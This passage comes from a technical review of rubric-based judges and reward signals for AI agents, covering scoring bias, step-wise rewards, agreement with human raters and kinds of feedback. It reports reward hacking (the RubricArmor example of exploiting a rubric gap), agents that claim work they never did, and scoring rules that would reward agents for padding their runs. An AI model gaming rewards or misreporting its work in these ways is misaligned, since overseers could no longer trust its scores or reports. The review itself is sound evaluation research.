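Extra dimensions may also be redundant. In *BenGER* (2026), which grades answers to German law problems, seven dimensions carry 90 of the 100 points. Those seven alone rank the systems in the same order as the full rubric. That isn't surprising given their weight, but a developer who only wants a ranking could use a shorter rubric. Someone using the grades to improve a system may still need the other dimensions, because a fault that doesn't change the ranking can be worth fixing.

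### Scale points and the order of the criteria

A judge that is told only that 10 is the best score has to decide for itself how a 6 differs from a 7. Describing what earns particular scores leaves less for the judge to decide. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) evaluate a model that plans programming lessons. They describe what earns a 5, a 3 and a 1, and they calibrated the scale in a pilot with human raters.

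Even when a rubric describes each score, the order of the descriptions can affect which score a judge picks. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models grade stories, summaries and chatbot answers, but not agents, using the same five score descriptions in different orders. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would have picked every position about 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time.

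Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was lowest with three or five points on the scale and higher with two or nine. The two-point result is only weak evidence against yes-or-no items, because the researchers made that scale by keeping two descriptions from a longer one. Answers to a factual question, such as whether a file exists, are probably less biased.

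When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion from its worst position to its best typically raised its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and at most by 0.8.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the order and average the scores. Wang and colleagues run their judge five times on each task, randomly reordering the dimensions each time, and report that averaging the results lowers the variance of the scores. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the score descriptions and measured how much averaging improved the correlation with human scores. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten orders, and averaging over five gave 87%. Running the judge ten times with the same order gave only 8%, so the benefit comes from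 shuffling rather than repetition.

Five shuffled passes take five times as much compute as one. With about the same compute, a developer could score each criterion in a separate call, as Oota and colleagues do, so that the criteria have no order.

Small shifts can change which attempt ranks first. When Xu and colleagues replaced one fixed order with an average over ten, the top-ranked of four answers changed for 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties, because a judge using one fixed order gives whole-number scores and often rates two answers equally, while averages over ten orders rarely tie.

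### Evidence, caps and vetoes

An agent can claim to have validated a file it never opened. A rubric can guard against this by giving points only for work recorded in the trajectory. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao et al., 2026) applies this rule to agents that work from a library of skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as detecting invoice fraud. For each task, the library contains the right skills, two unrelated ones and three that look relevant but aren't.

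The rubric has four dimensions: choosing the right skills (weight 0.4), following their key steps (0.3), doing things in the right order and passing results along (0.2), and checking the result (0.1). The score for following the steps is

following = sum of (weight × completion × evidence) / sum of weights,

where completion is 0, 0.5 or 1 for each step, and evidence is 1 if the trajectory shows the work and 0 if it doesn't. An unsupported claim therefore earns nothing. The drawback is that real work without a visible trace, such as checking a figure in hidden reasoning, earns nothing either.

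Missing a critical step caps the following score at 0.7. This looks mild, but the researchers keep a run as training material only if its total is at least 0.95. With full marks everywhere else, the cap gives

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91,

so one missed critical step is enough to reject the run. A cap and a threshold can together amount to a veto, even if neither looks like one.

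Mechanical evidence can also misfire. The rubric treats a skill as chosen once the agent opens its instructions. The score for choosing is

2 × right skills chosen / (skills chosen + right skills available).

Suppose an agent opens two similar procedures, rejects the wrong one and does everything else perfectly. The formula gives it 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 for choosing. A task with only one right procedure has no score for order, so the other weights add up to 0.8, and the total is (0.4 × 0.67 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.83. The run falls below the threshold because the agent opened both procedures to compare them.

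A fixed penalty is easier to defend where a fault makes the rest of the work useless. Wen and colleagues score lesson plans on structure, fit with the learner's profile and coverage of the teaching phases, then subtract a fixed penalty if the plan can't run, for instance because two steps each wait for the other. A good fit with the profile can't make up for this fault. The caps on the Analyst's scores in Li and colleagues' data pipeline have a similar purpose. However, Wen and colleagues' training compares each plan with others for the same request, so the penalty cancels out if every plan in the group is broken.

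Wen and colleagues compute these training scores with programs instead of a judge. The programs take little compute and always give the same plan the same score, but what they measure is shallow. For example, the score for fit with the learner is the share of keywords from the learner's profile that appear in the plan, so a plan can earn points by mentioning Java without adapting anything to a Java programmer.

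### General criteria or criteria for one task

A developer can reuse general criteria for any task, but these criteria rarely describe the specific mistake that matters. Criteria written for a single task can describe that mistake, but the developer has to write a new list for each task. As a compromise, *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) uses one rubric for each kind of reasoning skill.

A language model split solved problems and tool-using conversations into subgoals, and similar subgoals were grouped. Each group became a "skill prototype" with a typical pattern, a scale from 0 to 3 and a list of common traps. By the end of training, there were 424 prototypes for maths and 503 for tool use. During training, a small model matches each subgoal with a prototype, and the judge scores the subgoal by that prototype's rubric. For example, under the prototype for drawing conclusions from limits,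 an agent gets a 2 if it shows that a whole number is below 44.75 but doesn't conclude that the number is at most 44.

The comparison system used the same judge to score individual steps without prototypes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B on two maths tests and on BFCL, a test of tool use. The weight is the share of the reward that comes from the process score, and the rest comes from the final answer.

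| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| Plain step judge | 92.3 | 51.7 | 44.6 |
| Prototypes, weight 0.1 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| Prototypes, weight 0.3 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| Prototypes, weight 0.5 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| Prototypes, weight 0.7 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

Prototypes beat the plain judge by 3.5 to 11.6 points at a weight of 0.3, but did no better at any other weight, and at 0.7 the model ended up worse than before training. Jiang and Ferraro report the plain judge at only one weight, apparently also 0.3, so it might have improved with tuning too. Prototypes also beat the plain judge with a second model, Llama 3.2-3B, where accuracy on MATH500 was 63.4% compared with 48.3%.

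The scores also depend partly on outcomes. If subgoals scored 2 lead to a correct final result about as often as subgoals scored 3, a calibration step raises the 2s. The scores then reflect a subgoal's soundness less and its contribution to the result more.

### Attaching each item to a step

A task-specific checklist can still produce a coarse reward if the item scores are added into one total for the whole response, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In that paper, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each question and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

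A single total score for a solution can mislead because it treats all the steps alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to maths problems. They found that 18% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and 50% of the steps in solutions with an incorrect answer were right.

In their method, each item is a suggestion, a pitfall or a bonus. The judge decides whether the solution meets the item and which step it concerns. All the suggestions for a problem share 0.8 points, the pitfalls share −1.0 and the bonuses share 1.0, so a long list of one type can't swamp the others. The program adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem:

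step's advantage = outcome advantage + (step's points − average for that step) / standard deviation

Two attempts may do different things in their second step, so this comparison sometimes pairs steps that aren't equivalent. But without the comparison, average accuracy on six maths tests fell from 72.5% to 56.8%, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as one step.

With the same rubrics and judge, attaching rubric items to steps raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 75.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The choice of items mattered less, as the smaller model still reached between 70.9% and 72.0% with only suggestions, only pitfalls or only bonuses.

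Xie and colleagues also argue that a reward for the whole response teaches a model to check itself endlessly, because the rubric rewards visible effort. On AIME 2025, 57% of the untrained model's responses went in loops, compared with 48% after training with the whole-response reward and 27% after training with step-wise rewards, so neither reward increased looping. The number of self-correcting phrases per response did increase, from 0.9 to 25.4 with the whole-response reward and to 14.8 with step-wise rewards.

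Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 items from 100 solutions. They agreed with it on whether the solution met the item 89% of the time (kappa 0.76). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 55%, so neither answer was rare, which makes the kappa easier to trust than one for rare faults. When both the judge and the researchers assigned an item to a specific step, they chose the same step 81% of the time, so roughly one in five of these items may reward or penalise the wrong step. An outside check would be more convincing, because the researchers were checking their own system.

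With a much smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, accuracy was still 71.0%, higher than with the single total. A weaker judge may be enough for these rubrics because each item is narrow. Xie and colleagues tested them on maths and programming problems, where the model labels its own steps. They did not test tool use, though an agent's actions already have clear boundaries, which should help.

### Good approaches that aren't on the list

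The more exactly a rubric describes one way to solve a problem, the more it can penalise other ways. One example from the step-wise rubrics gives two equations, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric's three suggestions are to multiply the equations, expand the product and isolate the answer, 10, and it gives a bonus for not solving for x and y separately.

A student could also get 10 by solving for x and y separately. Under the published point values, that solution earns neither the 0.8 for suggestions nor the 1.0 for the bonus, while the short route earns all 1.8. Both solutions still count as correct in the outcome part of the reward. The gap in rubric scores may be a reasonable way to reward elegance, but it would be a poor measure of soundness.

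Judging against a single reference solution carries the same risk. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's plan for a maths problem by how well it covers and agrees with the steps of one reference plan. GPT-5.2 scores 85 out of 100, GLM-4.7 scores 8, and Qwen3-235B scores 7, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scores 40. These gaps may partly reflect how closely each model's plans resemble the expected form, as well as how well it plans.

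Writing the rubric from several solutions can reduce the problem. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, then compare the correct and incorrect attempts to find what separated them. They acknowledge that this doesn't help with approaches GPT-5 rarely uses.

Another option is to list mistakes instead of steps. An unusual solution can be correct without containing any particular step, as long as it avoids errors. In the experiments with one type of item, pitfalls gave 72.0%, slightly more than suggestions and only half a point less than the full rubric. A developer who worries about unforeseen approaches could therefore use mostly pitfalls without losing much, at least in maths.

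Zhu and colleagues let the judge mark a step as "not needed" under conditions written into the rubric, though someone still has to foresee those conditions. They also chose only tasks where the prescribed steps matter, meaning that agents rarely succeeded without the skill and that successful runs with it covered at least 70% of its key steps. The objection is weaker for such tasks. A company with a fixed procedure for compliance checks may want the agent to follow it even if another route would give the same answer.

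### Experts or models as authors

Experts know which mistakes matter, but paying them to write a separate rubric for each of thousands of tasks is usually too expensive. Language models write rubrics cheaply, and most of what they write is correct. Another model judged 98% of the 51,583 items in the step-wise maths rubrics valid, and two of the researchers agreed with that model on 92% of a sample of 100 items.

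Such a check can't reveal what a rubric leaves out, and omissions seem to be the bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues compared model-written rubrics for 50 test tasks with key points that people had listed. Only 2% of the rubrics' requirements were unsupported, but the rubrics covered 72% of the key points.

Other studies also find that rubrics leave things out. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models given no examples write less finely detailed rubrics than people do, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helps. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) finds that a rubric written from one point of view misses whole dimensions, and combines rubrics written from several roles. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows how a model can learn to exploit a gap during training. In one example, the rubric checks only the name of a capital city, so a response that adds a false fact still gets full marks.

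Gaps in a rubric are easier to find when there are real attempts to score. Zhu and colleagues first use a model-written rubric to score ten runs. A second model then proposes a correction, such as a stricter requirement for evidence. The program accepts the correction only if it improves the scoring of up to five other runs that the second model hasn't seen. The correction can't delete critical steps or change the weights, unlike the automatic rewriting of judge prompts described earlier. After three to six rounds, the share of human key points that the rubrics covered rose from 72% to 84%, as judged by a third model.

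The researchers then trained two small models on runs that passed both the final test and the rubric's threshold. The table shows how many of 50 new tasks each model solved:

| Training runs | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| Runs that passed the final test | 3 | 9 |
| Also passed the first rubric | 8 | 14 |
| Also passed the revised rubric | 12 | 16 |

Filtering with the first rubric helped each model solve five more tasks, and revising the rubric added four more for one model and two for the other. The benefit of using a process rubric is fairly clear here, but the benefit of revising it is less certain because each figure comes from one training run. Most of the benefit came from the key steps. When the researchers left them out of the revised rubric, the models solved only five and eight tasks.

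Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also revise rubrics against example responses. They have a model write several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good responses from bad, add criteria for overlooked faults and remove shallow ones. The resulting scores agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's scores did. On medical questions, training with these rubrics gave 4.5% better performance than training with rubrics from the strongest rival method.

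These comparisons use the expert rubric as the standard, so they can't show whether a model's rubric is ever better. But they do suggest a sensible way to divide the work, in which a model drafts the rubric and tests it on real runs, while an expert reads some high-scoring runs to look for faults that no item covers.

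## How reliable the scores and critiques are

A judge can be right in one respect and wrong in another, and most studies check only one or two. Take the delivery-time run again, where the second action searches for "cancelled" in a file that uses "canceled" and so deletes nothing. If a judge gives that action 3 out of 10, a developer can ask five different questions:

- Consistency: would the judge give it a 3 again tomorrow?
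- Agreement: would a person who read the same run also give it about a 3?
- Detection: does the judge notice faults like this one without flagging sound actions?
- Location: does it blame the deletion, or the averaging step where the wrong figures first appear?
- Explanation: is the reason it gives for the 3 true?

Suppose the judge writes, "The file contains no cancelled orders, so this step was unnecessary." The score is correct, is attached to the right action, and would pass any test of agreement, but the explanation is false. Training on the score alone would do no harm. An agent that reads the critique, however, would leave the deletion out of its next plan, and its averages would be wrong once the warehouse started entering zeros.

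A judge that does well on one test of reliability won't necessarily do well on another. For example, the efficiency judge from the GPA study gave nearly the same scores when it graded the same runs again, but it matched the human score on only about a third of them.

### Why agreement ranges from 0.5 to 0.9

Some of the highest agreement comes from grading against a concrete checklist. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 842 professional tasks, each built from a skill, a written procedure of the kind described in the previous section. A model drafted the criteria for each task. Two experts then split compound criteria into single ones and gave each an explicit condition for passing or failing.

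The judge, GPT-5.5 working as an agent, disagreed with the human verdict on 3.4% to 3.6% of 941 decisions about Opus 4.8's runs, for a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often, 3.3% of the time. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the criteria were met, so neither verdict was rare enough to distort kappa much.

Agreement was lower for phone tasks. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding the user's most common route and ordering a ride along it. GPT-5.4 Mini judged each run from its actions, screenshots and final answer. Four people each graded a share of 128 runs by Opus 4.6.

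In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents work out what the parts of small neural networks do. The agent forms a hypothesis about a part, plans and runs an experiment to test it, and writes an explanation. Two people and two model judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the plans and explanations. The table gives kappa for all three studies.

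| What the judge decided | Decisions | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks: is this criterion met? | 941 | 0.90–0.91 | not reported |
| Neural networks: is the description of the whole network right? | 62 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Phone tasks: did the run succeed? | 128 | 0.77 | not reported |
| Neural networks: is the description of this part right? | 110 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
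| Phone tasks: is this criterion met? | 1,094 | 0.69 | not reported |
| Neural networks: does the plan test the hypothesis? | 110 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The neural-network study allows the cleanest comparison, because the same human raters and judges answered all three of its questions. Agreement between the raters was 0.96 on descriptions but only 0.46 on plans, and the judges also agreed with the raters less on plans. A plan counted as sound if it directly tested the hypothesis's main prediction, and as partial if it was relevant but indirect or incomplete. Although the raters were graduate students with detailed instructions and examples, they disagreed about which plans were sound and which were partial.

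When two careful people agree this little, a coach that scores plans has no clear standard to match, and using a stronger model won't fix that. Khan and colleagues decided not to use plan soundness as an official measure. The 0.48 measures agreement between the lower of the two human scores and the lower of the two judges' scores. In a smaller sample of 68 plans, kappa between individual judges and individual people ranged from 0.23 to 0.59.

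Concrete questions are at most part of the explanation, because the phone tasks also had yes-or-no criteria and reached only 0.69. The wording of those criteria accounts for some of the errors. The judge and the annotators never disagreed on the 27 criteria about taps and selections, although the average rate would have produced three or four disagreements. They disagreed on 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported or answered, but also on 11.5% of those about something as simple as opening an app.

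The choice of judge matters at least as much. Jang and colleagues had six models judge the same 128 runs, and kappa with the human verdicts ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. The full-size GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa, well below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, because it rejected 27 runs that people had accepted. The original judge also did worse on other agents' runs, with a kappa of 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. Those samples had only 32 runs each, but they suggest that a judge's agreement with people on one agent's runs may not hold for another's.

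The checklist that reached 0.90 shows the same dependence. Li and colleagues had Sonnet 5.5 judge runs by three agents on the same 50 tasks. It ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.5 did, which the paper takes as a sign that the rubrics are robust. The scores themselves were much lower. For Opus 4.8 with access to the skill:

| | GPT-5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
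| Average share of result criteria met | 82% | 78% | not reported |
| Tasks with every result criterion met | 52% | 30% | 54% |
| Tasks with every process criterion met | 26% | 8% | 20% |

A gap of four points on single criteria became 22 points on whole tasks, because one extra rejection is enough to fail a task. So the kappa of 0.90 applies to this rubric with GPT-5.5 as the judge. It may also be high partly because GPT-5.5 drafted the criteria, since a model could be more likely to apply its own wording as intended. A developer who changes the judge should compare the new one with human verdicts, especially if a run must pass every item.

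### One step at a time or the whole run

Jang and colleagues tested two versions of a coach that scores every action, one that reads each action separately and one that reads the entire trajectory first. For the step-by-step version, they called GPT-5.4 Mini once per step and gave it one screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning. A criterion counted as met if any call marked it as met.

This version agreed less with people. Kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.61 on whether the run succeeded and from 0.69 to 0.51 on individual criteria. It credited 188 criteria that people had rejected, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run. But its accuracy of 81% implies that it wrongly rejected only about 20 criteria, compared with 69 for the other judge.

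Much of the leniency probably comes from the rule for combining the calls. Suppose that a call wrongly credits a given criterion 1% of the time. Over a run of 34 steps, the average for Opus 4.6 in this setting, the chance of at least one wrong credit is

1 − 0.99³⁴ ≈ 29%,

if the errors are independent. The rule also ignores later events. If an agent sets an alarm and then deletes it by accident, the criterion stays met.

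The step-by-step prompt also included the agent's written reasoning, while the prompt for the whole run contained only its actions, the screenshots and the final answer. Some of the extra credit may have come from the agent's description of what it was doing. Giving both versions the same material would separate the effect of that description from the effect of grading step by step.

The coach in MAPPA also scores actions separately. The calculation above doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't keep the best of many verdicts, but like any judge that looks at one step, it can't see what the agent did afterwards. A developer can avoid this problem and still get step scores by having the judge read the whole run and then label each step.

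### Four labels for every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that design to grade agents that operate a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and each subgoal depends on the ones before it. For example, an agent may have to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name.

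People labelled every step of one run per task, in this order:

- target: which subgoal the step is aimed at
- feasibility: whether the environment allows that subgoal at all
- progress: whether the step visibly advanced it
- completion: whether this is the step that first finished it

A click on "New Slide" targets the second subgoal. The click counts as progress if it visibly helps to create the slide, and as completion if the required slide now exists. If the program has no such button because of a fault, the subgoal is infeasible, and progress and completion are automatically labelled "no". The runs average 55 steps, and an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task. A second annotator labelled the run independently before reviewing the first annotator's labels. The set has 67,264 labels.

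The judge receives the entire run in a single request, with a screenshot for every step, and returns all four labels for each step. An early version sent a separate request for each subgoal at each step, which could mean thousands of requests per run. The single request is easier to organise but so large that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it.

The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. Each label counts only where the judge got the previous label right.

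| Label | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

Random labels in the right proportions would have a macro-F1 of about 50. If two raters use "yes" equally often, kappa is twice the macro-F1 (as a fraction) minus 1, so Sol's 94.3 for completion corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89 and its 74.7 for progress to about 0.49. The same judge can therefore be excellent on one label and mediocre on another, even on the same runs. Luna, the smallest model, was nearly as good as Sol at spotting completed subgoals and cost $15 instead of $250 for all 305 runs, but it was barely better than chance on progress.

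Feasibility was the weakest label because the judge, Sol, used "infeasible" at only 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for people. If those shares hold for the steps that count towards the score, a macro-F1 of 61.9 means that Sol's labels matched people's at about 86% of steps, but that it identified only about a fifth of the steps people labelled infeasible. More reasoning made the bias worse, as Sol used "infeasible" at 9.7% of steps with its reasoning switched off.

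Agents spent an average of 19 steps on impossible subgoals, compared with 6 on subgoals they completed. A coach that wrongly judges that the missing menu option exists would mark down all 19 steps as failures to find it, when the useful lesson is to recognise sooner that the subgoal is impossible.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other labels. For example, if a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, either answer on progress is defensible. But subjectivity can't be the main reason, because people agreed well on both labels, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87. A more likely reason is that the people had detailed written rules, which the published judge prompt leaves out. Under those rules, repeating a check that has already succeeded is not progress, and a substitute for a missing file makes the subgoal feasible only if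 it is a valid replacement. The prompt has the judge decide whether the subgoal is feasible and "being progressed towards" without defining either term. Adding the rules to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

The progress label also has a drawback as a reward, however well a judge reproduces it. A check normally counts as progress only if it reveals a problem or changes what the agent does next, so an agent rewarded for progress would learn to skip checks that usually find no problem, including the one that would have caught "0 rows removed".

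Errors in single labels matter less when many labels are combined. Sol agreed with the human labels on whether the agent ever completed a subgoal for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the second person. Wang and colleagues used Sol to compare 14 agents by subgoals completed, counting only those that people had marked as feasible, so their main ranking avoids the judge's worst label. Their breakdown by type of action does rely on the progress label. Large gaps in that breakdown, such as 92.5% of clicks making progress for Opus 4.8 and 39% for Minimax M3, are probably real, but differences of a point or two mean little.

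### Ranking agents is easier than grading one run

Average scores over many runs can be trustworthy even when the individual scores aren't. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), agents had five rounds of simulated experiments to find out which of 20 possible mechanisms a chemical reaction followed. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 scored the reasoning behind the experiments from 0 to 2. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then scored 60 pieces of reasoning, six from each of ten models, on prediction (whether the agent foresaw how the candidate mechanisms would respond differently) and design (whether the experiment tested the difference the agent had identified).

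The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare how two raters rank the same items:

| | Averages for ten models | 60 single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: judges and each chemist | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.72 |
| Prediction: the two chemists | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Design: judges and each chemist | 0.58, 0.82 | 0.41, 0.54 |
| Design: the two chemists | 0.60 | 0.73 |

For prediction, the judges ranked the models almost as the chemists did, but both the judges and the chemists were much less certain about any one piece of reasoning. The results for design are weaker, and with only ten models, the true value behind the 0.58 could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.88.

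Averaging helps because random errors cancel out. When one of the researchers scored 30 pieces of reasoning, the judges' scores typically differed from theirs by about 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 2. The study's averages for each model cover 120 pieces of reasoning, so if the errors were independent, an average would be off by only

0.5 / √120 ≈ 0.05.

People and the judges of neural-network experiments agreed on single plans with a kappa of only 0.48, but they ranked the four agents in the same order by the average soundness of their plans. However, averaging doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

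Random errors in a judge's scores mostly just slow reinforcement learning down, because it pools many scores. They can matter more when a developer has the judge pick the better of two attempts or sends one critique back to the agent, because the result then depends on a single verdict.

Not counting their own reasoning, the two judge models both gave the top score for design to 21 pieces. Each chemist's average rating for those pieces was 1.95, so high scores could be trusted. No piece got a 0 from both judges, so the study can't show whether a 0 for design would be reliable, which is the score a coach most needs to get right.

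### Does the critique name the real fault?

The step where a judge detects a problem may not be the step that caused it. Locating an error also seems somewhat harder than detecting it, since the GPA judges detected 95% of the labelled errors but located only 86%.

Labels like those in OSWorld-Pro don't fully solve this problem even when they are correct, because they show where an agent stopped making progress, which can be well after the mistake that caused it. If an agent saves a file in the wrong folder at step 12 and searches for it from step 30 to step 40, the search steps get the "no" labels, and someone still has to trace the search back to step 12.

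A correct category is poor evidence that the stated cause is true. Khan and colleagues measured something similar, although their agents were explaining neural networks rather than another agent's work. One small network reads a string of letters and outputs the share of them so far that are "x". Part of the network averages signals from all earlier positions, weighting them equally. An agent categorized this part correctly, as combining earlier positions into a running share. But it got the way the part works wrong, writing that it pays most attention to the positions with an "x".

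That was common. Each agent had to choose one of five categories for every part and then describe the part's role, with half credit for partly correct descriptions:

| Agent | Correct category | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% |

The description score is the lower of two judges' scores, which widens the gap a little. Still, someone who checked only the categories would have thought Qwen nearly as good as the others.

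The most direct way to test a critique of an agent's run would be to restart the run just before the step the critique blames, apply the correction it recommends, and count how often the final result improves. Researchers would also need to restart from the same point without the correction, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. If they tested the critique that called the deletion unnecessary, the corrected run would keep the cancelled orders and fail if any of them contained zeros.

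### Leniency, length and a judge's own models

Judges differ most in how strict they are. The six models that judged the same 128 phone runs passed between 20% and 39% of them. In training, this matters most when a judge's strictness varies with the kind of task, as it may have when the MAPPA coach gave regression tasks higher scores. The phone judge may also have been slightly more lenient on runs that used a single app than on runs that used several. It wrongly passed three single-app runs and wrongly failed none, while it wrongly failed five multi-app runs and wrongly passed none. These counts are too small to be sure.

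A scoring procedure can favour long runs even if the judge does not. When one favourable verdict at any step is enough for credit, as in the step-by-step version of the iOSWorld judge, every extra step adds another chance of undeserved credit. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of at least one wrong credit is 18% over 20 steps and 39% over 50. Training on such scores would reward an agent for prolonging its runs.

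These studies found little sign that judges favour models from their own family, which developers often worry about. On the phone tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed more runs by OpenAI's agents than OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Mini did, by 3 percentage points on average. Gemini passed fewer of the Claude runs than GPT-5.4 Mini, 35% compared with 39%, so the difference wasn't due to Gemini being more lenient in general. Opus 4.6 graded its own runs more strictly than four of the other five judges did.

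The chemistry study looked for the same bias by comparing its two judges. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 scored its own reasoning 0.04 points higher than Opus 4.7 did, and Opus scored its own reasoning 0.01 points higher than GPT-5.4 did. In the neural-network study, each judge rated its own model's descriptions of whole networks 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, a difference of about five descriptions out of 84, which didn't change the ranking. But on descriptions of single parts, GPT-5.4 rated its own lower than Gemini did.

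Wang and colleagues argue that their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, isn't biased because it ranked itself below four Claude models. That ranking uses the share of tasks with every feasible subgoal completed. By the share of feasible subgoals completed, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places with about 93% each, and the best Claude model got 91%. The GPT-5.6 models may simply have performed better on this measure, but a judge can overrate its own family without ranking it first. The Gemini comparison is stronger evidence because two judges from different companies scored the same runs.

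Using two judges and keeping the lower score, as Khan and colleagues do, limits the effect of one judge's favouritism. It also makes the scores harsher, so it suits cases where scoring bad work too high is worse than scoring good work too low.

### Judges that open the files

An agent's account of its own work can mislead a judge that relies on it. In the chemistry study, the judges read the agent's reasoning but did not see how informative the experiment turned out to be. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to work through the four reasoning steps explicitly, the average score for prediction rose for all nine. But the share of reactions whose mechanism the models identified correctly changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and no change was clearly different from zero.

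One remedy is to let the judge gather evidence. The judge in SkillForgeBench is an agent that can inspect both the trajectory and the files that exist when the run ends. In one task, an agent must correct errors in a list of references. A judge limited to the transcript may have only the agent's statement that it corrected every entry, while one with access to the files can compare the finished list with the verified references. In the data science pipeline, such a judge could load X_train.pkl and see that the two new columns are missing, even though the code never printed the column names.

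The agreement of 0.90 in that study is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much access to the files helped. The phone judge saw only screenshots, actions and a final answer, but it was also a weaker model with different criteria. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.5 on the same criteria without the files, which would have isolated the effect of access. The steadiness of the scores gives a faint hint of that effect. Between two runs of the judge, the share of tasks that met every process criterion fell from 26% to 20%, while the two shares for finished results moved by 2 and 4 points. On 50 tasks, those are changes of one to three tasks, so chance could explain them.

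Inspection helps most with claims the judge can check by opening a file or running a program, such as whether a table has the right columns. It can't settle whether a plan was sensible, which people also disagree about. The final files also may not be enough to score each step, because a later action may have overwritten what an earlier one produced. A developer who wants evidence for every step has to save a copy of the working folder after each action, or at least record which files changed, and give the judge the version for the step it is scoring.

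## The kinds of feedback a coach can give

A coach that has found a real fault can report it in several forms, and the form limits what anyone can do with it. Take the Data Engineer that prepared the bicycle rentals and lost its new columns for the hour and for holidays, because its code had already listed the columns to keep. A coach could respond in six ways:

| Kind of feedback | What the coach gives for this action |
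|---|---|
| One number | 6 out of 10 |
| A score per dimension | Plan quality 9, execution 4 |
| A located error | "The fault is in the line that lists the columns to keep." |
| A critique | "Adding the hour and the holiday was a good idea, since both affect demand. But the code lists the columns before it creates these two, so the saved tables don't contain them." |
| A corrected action | The same code, with the list moved below the lines that create the columns |
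| Transferable advice | "Before saving a table, compare its columns with the ones you meant to keep." |

### What each kind is good for

A training program can use a number directly, as MAPPA does when it turns a score into a reward for each action. An agent about to try again can do much less with a number. The Data Engineer can't tell from a 6 whether to change its columns, its file names or something else. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) points out that using scores to get a better action takes an extra procedure, such as having the agent propose several actions and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the coach gives them all the same score, this amounts to picking at random.

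A score of 9 for the plan and 4 for the execution shows that only the execution needs work. But standard reinforcement learning needs a single reward, and merging the two scores into one hides which part to improve.

A located error narrows the search, though the agent still has to work out what to do instead. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested how much that matters in 50 small text games. The agent wrote a plan of up to four commands, a program checked it, and the agent had four attempts in all. In one game the agent planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The table shows how many games two models won with each kind of feedback:

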